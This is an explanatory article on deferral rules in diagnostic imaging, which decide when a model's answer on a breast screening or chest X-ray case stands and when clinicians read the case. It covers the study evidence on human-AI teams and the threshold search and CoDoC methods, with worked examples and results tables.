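# Deferral rules in diagnostic imaging: sending cases to one clinician, to a group, or to the model alone

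## What does a deferral rule decide?

In diagnostic imaging, a deferral rule determines, for each case, whether a model's answer stands or clinicians decide. The model is a program trained on past images to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease. Clinicians have traditionally read every image. Most of them are radiologists, though some programmes also use specially trained radiographers. A model that answered for some of the images would save clinicians work and might catch disease they overlook. It would also make its own mistakes, so someone has to decide beforehand which images it may answer for.

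Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). The United Kingdom performs more than 2 million of these a year, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, the Cambridge radiologist Fiona Gilbert says that fewer than one in 100 screened women have cancer.

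### One mammogram, from image to recall

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has breast images taken at a routine appointment. The model uses them to produce a score, with higher scores indicating a higher estimated likelihood of disease. Scales differ between products, but her score is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Someone has to choose an operating point, the score above which the model's answer counts as a yes rather than a no. Lowering the operating point catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

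A deferral rule adds the option of handing the case over. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes the simplest version, for machine-learning models in general, which uses two cut-offs. The model's negative answer stands if the score is below the lower cut-off, its positive answer stands if the score is above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. If the lower cut-off is 0.05, the woman in our example, who scored 0.04, gets a letter with a normal result and no clinician looks at her images. If she had scored 0.40, clinicians would have read them and either returned her to routine screening or recalled her to an assessment clinic for more tests, possibly including a biopsy.

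Researchers later judge whether that decision was right by comparing it with the reference standard, the evidence they take as the truth about a case. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, for instance, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) used pathology to confirm the cancers and two years of normal follow-up to confirm that the other women were healthy. The length of follow-up matters because a cancer that everyone missed may surface only when the woman develops symptoms, so a study with one year of follow-up will count fewer of these cancers than one with three.

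Designers fit the cut-offs on a tuning set, a collection of past cases with model scores, clinicians' decisions and known outcomes. CoDoC, the deferral system that Dvijotham and Cemgil describe in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023), needs only those three items for each case and no access to the images. A cut-off that works on the tuning set may not work at a hospital with other scanners or older patients, because a score of 0.04 may not mean the same thing there. This difference between the cases used to fit a system and the cases on which it is used is called distribution shift.

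### Who reads the deferred cases

"Clinicians decide" can mean different things. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. European programmes mostly use double reading, in which two clinicians read each image and a further opinion or a discussion settles any disagreement. The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England requires double reading. Services there can set their software to hide the first reader's opinion from the second reader, although paperwork sometimes reveals it.

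Arbitration settles disagreements between readers. Some English services leave it to a third, experienced reader, and others convene a small panel. Either way, the result is a group decision, meaning one answer formed from several clinicians' readings by vote, averaging, arbitration or discussion. Services with a high recall rate may also arbitrate cases in which both readers saw something abnormal. Because arbitrators see only cases already flagged by at least one reader, they can remove needless recalls but, according to the NHS Breast Screening Programme's guidance, cannot increase the number of cancers found.

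Yao and Chae (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that double reading effectively doubles the human labour in a workflow where the vast majority of examinations are negative. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports what the second reader added across 99,013 screens. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second radiologist added 612 recalls, which brought 82 more cancers and 530 more false alarms, so each extra cancer took about 1,200 extra reads to find.

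Double reading does not have to raise false alarms. In an English analysis of 805,206 women, covered in Diagnostic Imaging's *Double Reading with Arbitration Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms*, double reading with arbitration found more cancers than single reading and recalled fewer women. The effect on false alarms depends largely on how a programme handles disagreements. If it recalls every woman either reader flags, false alarms can only go up, whereas arbitration can bring them back down. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites English data in which the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and of lower grade, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have done harm.

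### Counting right and wrong answers

For its guideline on double reading, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies with 252,240 participants and converted the results into counts per 1,000 women, 7 of whom had cancer. The last column and bottom row are additions calculated from those counts.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Single reading | Double reading, disagreements settled | Every woman called negative |
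|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, called positive | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Cancer, called negative (missed) | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| No cancer, called positive (false alarm) | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| No cancer, called negative | 943 | 953 | 993 |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | 94.8% | 95.9% | 99.3% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader or model calls positive. Here it is 75% for single reading and 83% for double reading, which is 5 of 7 and 6 of 7 women after rounding to whole women. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader or model calls negative. It is 95% for single reading (943 of 993) and 96% for double reading (953 of 993).

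Ranking the columns by plain accuracy puts them the wrong way round. A programme that sent every woman a normal result without reading her mammogram would be right 99.3% of the time, more often than any radiologist in the table, but would miss every cancer. This is because 993 of every 1,000 women are healthy and only 7 have cancer. For the same reason, even a one-point drop in specificity matters, because it adds about 10 false alarms per 1,000 women, more than the number of cancers.

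The table is useful for definitions but weaker as evidence about double reading. The confidence intervals for the two sensitivities overlap widely, all three studies used film rather than digital mammography, and follow-up ranged from one to three years. Elsewhere in the document, the European Commission pools a different set of studies, in which double reading produced more false positives rather than fewer, with an increase of 443 per 100,000 mammograms.

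Sossavi and colleagues tested a commercial model as first reader, with its operating point set to match the average sensitivity of five radiologists. Its sensitivity was 83.6% against their 84.3%, but its specificity was 71.5% against their 84.5%. A second radiologist then reviewed every case and gave the final answer, which recovered some of the lost specificity. When the results were reweighted to a population in which 0.6% have cancer, the process would still have recalled 208 women per 1,000 when the model read first and 168 when a radiologist did. Both rates are far above what screening programmes accept, presumably in part because 95 of the 220 women in the test set had cancer, so the difference between the rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

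### Four arrangements that look alike

A hospital can use a model alongside its clinicians in four ways, only one of which allows the model's answer to be used without a clinician's input.

The most cautious option is to use the model only for advice. The model marks suspicious areas or shows its score, and the clinician decides every case. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, calls this decision support. It may improve the reading but saves little labour. In AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe?*, the German researcher Katalinic says that when software tagged images in advance, radiologists read those tagged normal faster and spent longer on the conspicuous ones, and their workload hardly changed.

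A model can also replace one of the two readers. Karin Dembrower's group in Stockholm tested this, and AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports fewer false positives overall when the model took over one radiologist's independent read. In a variant in the 2026 review, the model counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first human reader. If they disagree, a second human reads the images. In a simulation on more than 280,000 examinations, this removed up to 87% of second human reads, while a clinician still looked at every image.

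Sorting, often called triage, uses the score to decide how much human reading an image gets. AuntMinnie's *AI can safely reduce breast imaging workload as third reader* describes a simulation in which a commercial system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring below 7, and two read the rest. The Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled over 100,000 women, sorted cases in the same way, but its radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. It is therefore hard to credit the trial's results to sorting or advice alone. Britain's EDITH trial will test whether one specialist is enough for most images, though NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* states that a specialist will still see every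 scan.

Finally, the model can decide some cases alone. In the AITIC trial (abstract in the Institut national du cancer's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*), examinations that the model classed as low-risk counted as normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with the model's support.

Only this last arrangement is deferral in the strict sense. In the scheme of Madras and colleagues, the system's answer is the model's unless the model defers, in which case it is the person's. There is no such switch when the model advises a clinician or replaces a reader. Sorting is close, since a low score replaces a second opinion, but it determines whether one clinician or two read the case. AITIC's rule is a one-sided version of deferral, in which the model alone could clear a woman but not recall her.

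When a report gives only the labour saved, readers can use the size of the saving to tell sorting from strict deferral. Moving from two human reads per image to one saves at most half of the reads, leaving arbitration aside. AITIC cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%, so many images must have had no human read.

Official advice in Europe has not gone that far. The 2026 printing of the European Commission's guidelines suggests double reading over single reading and using a model to support double reading. It suggests not replacing double reading with a single reader plus a model. Neither recommendation on AI covers images that no person reads, and the panel rates the certainty of the evidence for both as very low.

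### What every rule trades

Any deferral rule makes a trade-off between missed disease, false alarms, and the number of human reads per case. If the rule defers every case, clinicians read every case and the error rates are theirs; if it defers none, there are no human reads and the error rates are the model's. Between these extremes, moving a cut-off changes at least one of the three quantities, and usually more than one.

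In AITIC, reads fell by more than 60%, cancer detection rose by over 15% and recalls rose by around 14%, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Most screening recalls turn out to be false alarms, so the programme also called back more healthy women. Statistics can't settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against the fear caused by a recall letter and a radiologist's time.

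A claim that gives only two of the quantities is therefore incomplete. Yao and Chae discuss a retrospective Norwegian study in which triage by score could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. Judging that result would also require the number of recalls. It would require the number of interval cancers, those that appear between screening rounds, as well, because "screen-detected" covers only cancers that the existing readers had already found.

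### From rejecting to deferring

The idea is older than its medical use. Madras and colleagues trace it to C. K. Chow, who studied how a classifier's error rate falls as it leaves more cases unanswered. In this tradition, called classification with a reject option, the designer sets a fixed penalty for each unanswered case, and the machine answers only when its expected error is below that penalty. Madras and colleagues objected that a person still has to decide the rejected cases and errs more on some than on others. They replaced the fixed penalty with the person's error on each case and called the result learning to defer. Other researchers took up the name from 2018 on, and it covers machine-learning methods that learn where to send each case from data on the model's and the readers' errors. The reject option is the special case in which the person is equally reliable on every case. Madras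 and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. A reject rule would pass these to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, it is better to keep the model's uncertain answer. Their experiments used partly synthetic decision-makers because records of real people's decisions were hard to obtain.

A deferral rule can beat both the clinician and the model only if they err on different cases, a condition called complementarity. If the model missed exactly the cancers that the radiologist missed, no routing between the two could recover any of those cancers. The 2026 review gives a reason to expect some complementarity in radiology. People tend to miss things through perceptual slips, fatigue or distraction, while models tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of cases or for lack of clinical context, and these errors overlap only in part.

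## When can clinicians and a model do better together than either alone?

A count of who gets each case right shows how far a clinician and a model complement each other. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 cases without seeing each other's answers, and researchers then compare the answers with the reference standard. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
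|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 730 | 120 |
| **Model wrong** | 90 | 60 |

The model is right on 850 of the 1,000 cases (85%) and the clinician on 820 (82%). Both are wrong on 60. A perfect router, which always picks whichever is right, would therefore get 940 cases right (94%), the most any deferral rule can achieve on these cases.

This ceiling depends on how much the clinician's and the model's errors overlap, as well as on their accuracies. If the clinician had missed all 150 of the model's errors, plus 30 others, the ceiling would be 85% and the clinician would add nothing. If the two were never wrong on the same case, it would be 100%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 27 cases, and the ceiling would be 97.3%. The example assumes more overlap because some images, such as those with very faint lesions, are hard for everyone.

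### What a real rule can reach

A real rule has to assign each case before anyone knows who is right. Suppose it sends the clinician 60 of the 90 cases that only she gets right, but also 20 of the 120 that only the model gets right. It gains 60 correct answers and loses 20, so the score rises from 850 to 890, or 89%. Sending her cases that both get right or both get wrong doesn't change the score, but it takes up her time.

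More generally, if a rule defers a share *r* of the 90 and a share *g* of the 120, the number of correct answers is 850 + 90*r* − 120*g*. A rule that defers at random has *r* equal to *g*, so its score falls from 850 towards 820 as it defers more. A rule beats the model only if *r* is more than a third larger than *g*.

So there are two conditions for a gain: complementarity, and something available before the decision that indicates which party is likely to be right.

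The first condition is easy to overrate, because a high perfect-router ceiling doesn't show that the second party knows anything useful. With yes-or-no answers, one party is right whenever the two disagree. A coin toss in place of the clinician would be right on about half of the model's 150 errors, giving a ceiling of 92.5%, barely below the clinician's 94%. Anyone with both parties' answers and the reference standard can compute such a ceiling, as researchers have done for tuberculosis software.

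Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a stricter bound, which is how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the information available at the time. In practice, they fit one statistical predictor of the truth to the model's answers alone and another to the model's and the human's answers together, then measure how much better decisions based on the second predictor are. Random answers in place of the human's would add nothing by this measure. In their experiment, online participants gained more from a model that provided more information they lacked.

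Even this bound can be too optimistic for deferral. Using both answers on every case saves no labour, because a clinician must read every image. A rule meant to save readings must assign each case before a clinician has looked at it, often using little more than the model's score.

Plain accuracy also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed disease. In the example, the 60 rescued cases might all be false alarms that the clinician prevented, and the 20 lost cases might all be cancers that the model would have caught. Accuracy would still rise by four percentage points. Researchers can show both kinds of error by making separate tables for patients with and without the disease.

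### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists use a model's predictions and then calculated which cases should go to whom. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals.

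The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray by itself, with the model's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. For each possible finding, the radiologists marked a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which part of the lung looks denser than it should, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, which concerns the heart and the centre of the chest.

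The experiment had three versions:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients under all four conditions. Their four sessions were at least two weeks apart, to let memories of the images fade.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the predictions and then with them.

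The repeat readings let the researchers see how the same person's opinion of the same image changed.

The reference standard was the opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York, who assessed every patient. A finding counted as present if their average probability exceeded 50%. The researchers argue that most chest findings have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends on what the first radiologist suspected. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel. If the panel shares an error with other radiologists, the model gets no credit for avoiding it. The main results held under several other versions of the standard, including one built from the other participants' readings.

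Measured this way, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.85. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Statistically combining the model's and the radiologists' probabilities raised the AUC to 0.88, which suggests that the radiologists' probabilities contained information that the model's didn't.

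The clinicians did not achieve that gain when they saw the model's predictions. Their probabilities moved towards the model's, closing the average gap by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. Part of that improvement may come from how the reference standard was built, since the five experts who set it also had the history.

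On average, the model's predictions had little effect on radiologists' performance because they helped in some cases and hurt in others. They helped when the model was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been highly confident that a finding was absent.

### Two mistakes in using the model's advice

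Extra information should never hurt someone who uses it perfectly. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. They described each revision with an equation:

log-odds after seeing the prediction = *b* × evidence from the model + *d* × log-odds before

The odds of a finding are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only the evidence she had not already used in her own reading.

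In the best-fitting version of the equation, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave the model far too little weight compared with their own opinion, a mistake the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the model's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an opacity, and the model's prediction, considered by itself, would multiply the odds by four. If the prediction were independent evidence, she should move to 50%. With the estimated weights, she moves to about 30%. But if the prediction is based on the same faint shadow that she noticed and discounted, even that increase may be a mistake. The right probability may still be 20%, or even lower if a real opacity would usually have produced a higher score.

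Underweighting the model's prediction can't cause that on its own, because the radiologist still adjusts in the right direction, only too little. Any prediction that changes her decision would also have changed a perfect reasoner's. Treating overlapping evidence as independent can make her adjust too much or in the wrong direction.

The researchers checked this by grouping the readings by the expected effect of the second mistake. In 25% of readings, the radiologist was still expected to move in the right direction without overshooting, and the predictions reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 52%, the mistake could have made the radiologist overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. In the remaining readings, about 22%, the mistake was expected to send the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. Weighted by the share of readings in each group,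 the three effects nearly cancel out, which is consistent with the little change in the average error overall.

### Why they favour the model or the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out the best way to assign cases. For each level of the model's prediction, they compared the model alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the prediction. The cost of each option was the harm from wrong decisions plus $10 for each reading by a radiologist. They counted a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' recommendations.

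Showing radiologists the model's prediction was rarely the best option. When the model predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, seeing the prediction improved the radiologists' readings, but the model alone did better. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the model, and did best without seeing its prediction. Seeing the predictions also didn't save radiologists time.

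The best way to split cases between radiologists and the model depends on how much a missed finding costs. For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs so much that reading time hardly matters, radiologists should take 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the model's prediction. The policy with the fewest harmful errors would also save $4.90 per case in reading costs compared with having a radiologist read every case alone.

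This is a deferral rule, and it meets both conditions from the invented example. Radiologists had information the model lacked, and the model's score indicated when that information was likely to matter.

The policy was tested only by calculation from past readings, and no radiologist worked under it. Radiologists who knew that the model had kept the clear cases might have read the rest differently. The analysis handles one finding at a time, whereas real reports cover many. Few patients had scores above 0.8, so the results provide little evidence about letting the model make confident positive calls. A different model would also change how cases are split, and CheXpert dates from 2019.

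The researchers' preference for having radiologists and the model handle cases separately also depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If radiologists used the model's predictions as Bayes' rule requires, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the model's help. The experiment did not test whether training could teach them to do this. Participants had seen 50 example X-rays with the model's output before they started, which was evidently not enough to prevent the mistakes.

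### How often do teams beat the better party?

Chest radiology is not unusual in this respect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The pooled measure was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Researchers conventionally regard 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium.

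Teams of people and AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The AI usually improved people's performance, but on average an organisation would have done better to let the stronger party work alone.

Results varied widely around that average, depending largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The team beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people scored 81% at classifying bird images, the AI 73% and the team 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, the second condition, knowing who is likely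 to be right, would be the one that most often fails. Their explanation is a hypothesis that the pooled data do not test directly.

A newer and larger analysis from the same research group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found a similar pattern. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results, but did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.35 across the 171 results that also included the AI alone. A team can improve on its clinicians and still do worse than its model, so the scarcity of results for the AI alone may help explain why reviews of the medical literature often sound more optimistic. Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, reported benefits for human-AI teams, but the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently.

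Liu and colleagues pooled 52 health-care studies in 2025. According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the model's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the model worked in sequence, with one handing over to the other. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, describes a health-care review that also found that teams rarely outperformed both. Outside imaging, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the models alone.

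Clinicians and a model together sometimes do better than either alone, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a new team will. An average such as −0.23 can't show how rare these wins are, because it could come from many narrow losses or from a mixture of large wins and larger losses.

It also matters less that a clinician and model together perform worse than the model alone where the law or professional rules require a clinician to decide. The relevant comparison there is with clinicians working alone, and teams usually do better than they do. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a single accuracy score can hide rare but very serious errors. A clinician who catches some of those may be worth keeping even if average accuracy falls slightly.

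### Advice and routing are different tests

Advocates of deferral can reply that most of these experiments tested AI advice rather than deferral. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. A deferral rule can withhold the model's opinion on the cases it sends to a clinician, so it can avoid the two mistakes in the radiology experiment.

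Only three of the 106 experiments fixed in advance which parts of the work went to people and which to the AI. Their four results averaged +0.22, favouring the team over the better of the two working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four results are too few to show that routing works, and the other 366 can't show that it fails because they didn't test it.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, object to the pessimistic reading on other grounds. They point out that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments, with neither interpreting the other, has well-documented gains. They also re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants typically had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions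 that gave participants the right answer after each case.

Teams did somewhat better with that feedback. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, they scored +0.12 with it and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain these results.

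That lesson would be hard to apply in screening. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, and a radiologist who clears a mammogram may not find out for years, if ever, that she missed a cancer. A deferral rule depends on the same late outcomes, but its designers can gather them from thousands of past cases before applying the rule to new ones.

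## How can a rule use the model's score to decide who reads a case?

The simplest way to build a deferral rule from the score is to find two cut-offs by trial. Researchers try many pairs of cut-offs on a tuning set, deferring the cases that score between them. They use the recorded decisions to calculate how well each pair would have done, and keep the best. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) call this method threshold search in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, the preprint that introduced CoDoC.

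### An early test on German mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tried threshold search on records from the German screening programme. The records covered 1,193,197 examinations of 453,104 women at eight sites between 2007 and 2020. The researchers used images from six sites to train the model, choose the cut-offs and run a first test. The other two sites supplied a second test set of 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. Vara, the Berlin company that employed several of the authors, funded the study.

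The researchers set the lower cut-off by the share of cancers that scored above it, and the upper one by the share of normal examinations that scored below it. If they set these shares at 97% and 98%, for instance, the model wrongly clears about 3% of cancers and wrongly flags about 2% of normal examinations. A radiologist decides the cases that score between the two cut-offs. The table shows the results at the two new sites, reweighted to match the mix of cases in real screening.

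| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the model correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Deferral, cut-offs at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, cut-offs at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, cut-offs at 99% and 97% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The model alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the average radiologist. But when the model decided only the examinations with very low or very high scores and radiologists read the rest, the combination beat the average radiologist on both measures, by 2.6 points of sensitivity and 1.0 point of specificity with the middle pair of cut-offs. The model's AUC was 0.982 on the examinations it decided, compared with 0.951 on all of them. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing doubtful cases makes any test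 easier. The model also did better than the radiologists on those same examinations, which is stronger evidence for letting it decide them.

The other two rows show the first section's trade-off in real data. Stricter cut-offs for clearing women and looser ones for flagging them find more cancers, but they leave more examinations to read and cause more false alarms.

The cut-offs also worked on new data. The middle pair raised sensitivity by 3.6 points and specificity by 0.4 on the data used to choose it, by 4.0 and 0.5 in the first test, and by 2.6 and 1.0 at the two new sites.

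The study measured sensitivity only on cancers that double reading had found, so the radiologist's 87.2% is the share of those cancers that a single reader flagged. Leibig and colleagues therefore cannot say whether their rule would have caught more of the interval cancers or cleared the women who had them.

They also assumed in the simulation that radiologists would accept every answer the model gave. The product they describe is closer to decision support than to this strict deferral, because a radiologist could still overrule the model. The product would fill in a normal report for an examination the model had cleared, and would warn about a suspicious one only after the radiologist had rated it as unsuspicious.

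### Why few cancers leave the cut-offs undecided

Threshold search works well when the tuning set contains many cancers. With only a few cancers, many pairs of cut-offs fit the data equally well.

Suppose a hospital has a tuning set of 500 examinations. On all but five, the model and the radiologist are both right or both wrong, so only these five can guide the choice of cut-offs:

| Score | Who was right |
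|---|---|
| 0.12 | only the model |
| 0.27 | only the radiologist |
| 0.41 | only the radiologist |
| 0.58 | only the radiologist |
| 0.83 | only the model |

A rule that defers scores from 0.26 to 0.59 gets all five cases right, as does a rule that defers scores from 0.13 to 0.82 and every rule in between. But the wider band would send far more future patients' images to radiologists. These would include the images of a woman with cancer who scored 0.17, who under the narrower band would get a letter saying her result was normal.

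Picking the midpoint of each gap would set the boundaries, but their positions would depend on only a handful of examinations. One more case at 0.20 that only the model got right would shift the lower boundary. Because cancer is rare among screened women, even a tuning set of several thousand examinations may contain only a few dozen cancers, and a reader will have missed only some of those.

### How CoDoC draws the boundary

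CoDoC is an attempt to solve this problem. It leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, which matters because manufacturers often sell locked models that hospitals cannot retrain. The method has five steps.

1. For each case in the tuning set, record the model's score, the clinician's decision and the reference standard.
2. Sort the cases into four groups, by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician called her positive. The groups are the patients the clinician *caught*, those she *missed*, her *false alarms*, and the healthy patients she *cleared*.
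3. Draw a smooth curve for each group, showing how common each score is within it.
4. Choose a weight between 0 and 1 that says how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.
5. For every possible score, calculate whether deferring would do more good than harm, and defer wherever it would.

The smoothing in the third step uses a standard technique called kernel density estimation. The method spreads each case into a small hump centred on its score, then adds up the humps, so the curve's height at 0.20 also reflects cases at 0.17 and 0.22. If the humps are too narrow, the curve breaks up into spikes and the designer is back to threshold search. If they are too wide, real differences between scores disappear. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues chose the width that worked best on a separate set of cases. For British mammograms, they fitted the curves on 12,169 cases, 243 of them cancers,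 and compared widths on another 48,586.

The fifth step uses a formula, which the preprint calls the advantage function. If the score is below the operating point, the model's answer is no, so handing the case to a clinician changes the result only if the clinician says yes. That improves the result if the patient has the disease and worsens it if she doesn't. If the score is above the operating point, the model's answer is yes, so handing the case over changes the result only if the clinician says no. That prevents a false alarm if the patient is healthy and misses the disease if she isn't.

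Let λ be the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity. If the aim is to make the weighted sum of the two as large as possible, the advantage of deferring at a given score is:

- below the operating point: λ × caught − (1 − λ) × false alarms
- above the operating point: (1 − λ) × cleared − λ × missed

Each word stands for the height of that group's curve at a given score. The designer scales the curves so that *caught* and *missed* together cover all patients with the disease, and *false alarms* and *cleared* together cover all patients without it. The rule defers wherever the advantage is above zero. The edges of the deferral region are the scores where the advantage crosses zero, or the operating point, where the rule switches from one formula to the other.

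### One score, worked through

Suppose 100,000 women are screened, 700 of them have cancer, and the operating point is 0.50. The following numbers are invented. A narrow band of scores around 0.30 contains 14 women with cancer and 1,000 healthy women. The radiologist catches 10 of the 14 cancers and recalls 100 of the healthy women.

The model would send all of these women a normal letter. Deferring their cases would find 10 of the 700 cancers (1.43%) and cause false alarms for 100 of the 99,300 healthy women (0.10%). With λ at 0.5, the advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 1.43% − 0.5 × 0.10%, or +0.66%, so the rule defers. With λ at 0.05, the advantage is 0.05 × 1.43% − 0.95 × 0.10%, or about −0.02%, so the rule keeps the model's answer.

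The weights are easier to judge when expressed as the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed cancer. Healthy women outnumber those with cancer by about 142 to 1, so weighting sensitivity and specificity equally makes one missed cancer as bad as 142 false alarms. At a λ of 0.05, a missed cancer counts as about 7.5 false alarms. Deferring in this band adds 10 false alarms for each cancer found, so it is worthwhile with equal weights but not at a λ of 0.05.

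At higher scores, λ has the opposite effect. Suppose that around 0.70 there are 70 women with cancer, of whom the radiologist misses 7, and 500 healthy women, of whom she clears 400. The model would recall them all. Deferring to the radiologist therefore prevents 400 false alarms but misses 7 cancers, which is about 57 false alarms prevented for each cancer missed. The rule keeps the model's answer when λ is 0.5 and defers when it is 0.05. A programme will therefore defer mostly among women the model would have cleared if it aims to find more cancers, and mostly among those the model would have flagged if it aims to reduce needless recalls.

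If the four curves are accurate, no other rule based on the score alone can achieve a better weighted sum, because this rule picks the better option at each score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues prove this and note that threshold search applies the same principle to unsmoothed counts instead of curves.

CoDoC also addresses Madras and colleagues' objection to the reject option. Where the model is unsure but the radiologist does even worse, the radiologist's advantage is negative and CoDoC uses the model's answer.

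The formula doesn't account for the radiologist's time. Deferring the band around 0.30 takes 1,014 readings, and the rule would defer it for any advantage, however small. Designers who want to save more labour can add a penalty for each deferral, which CoDoC allows. This shrinks the deferral region to the scores where a reading helps most.

### What it achieved on British mammograms

The main British test used the records of 25,856 women screened between 2012 and 2015. Within 39 months, 414 of them had a cancer confirmed by biopsy. When CoDoC handed its deferred cases to the first reader, it gave the following results with two different settings:

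| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, set to raise sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
| CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The British readers look much worse than the German ones, mostly because the British figures also count cancers that were diagnosed over the next three years, many of which may not have been visible at the time.

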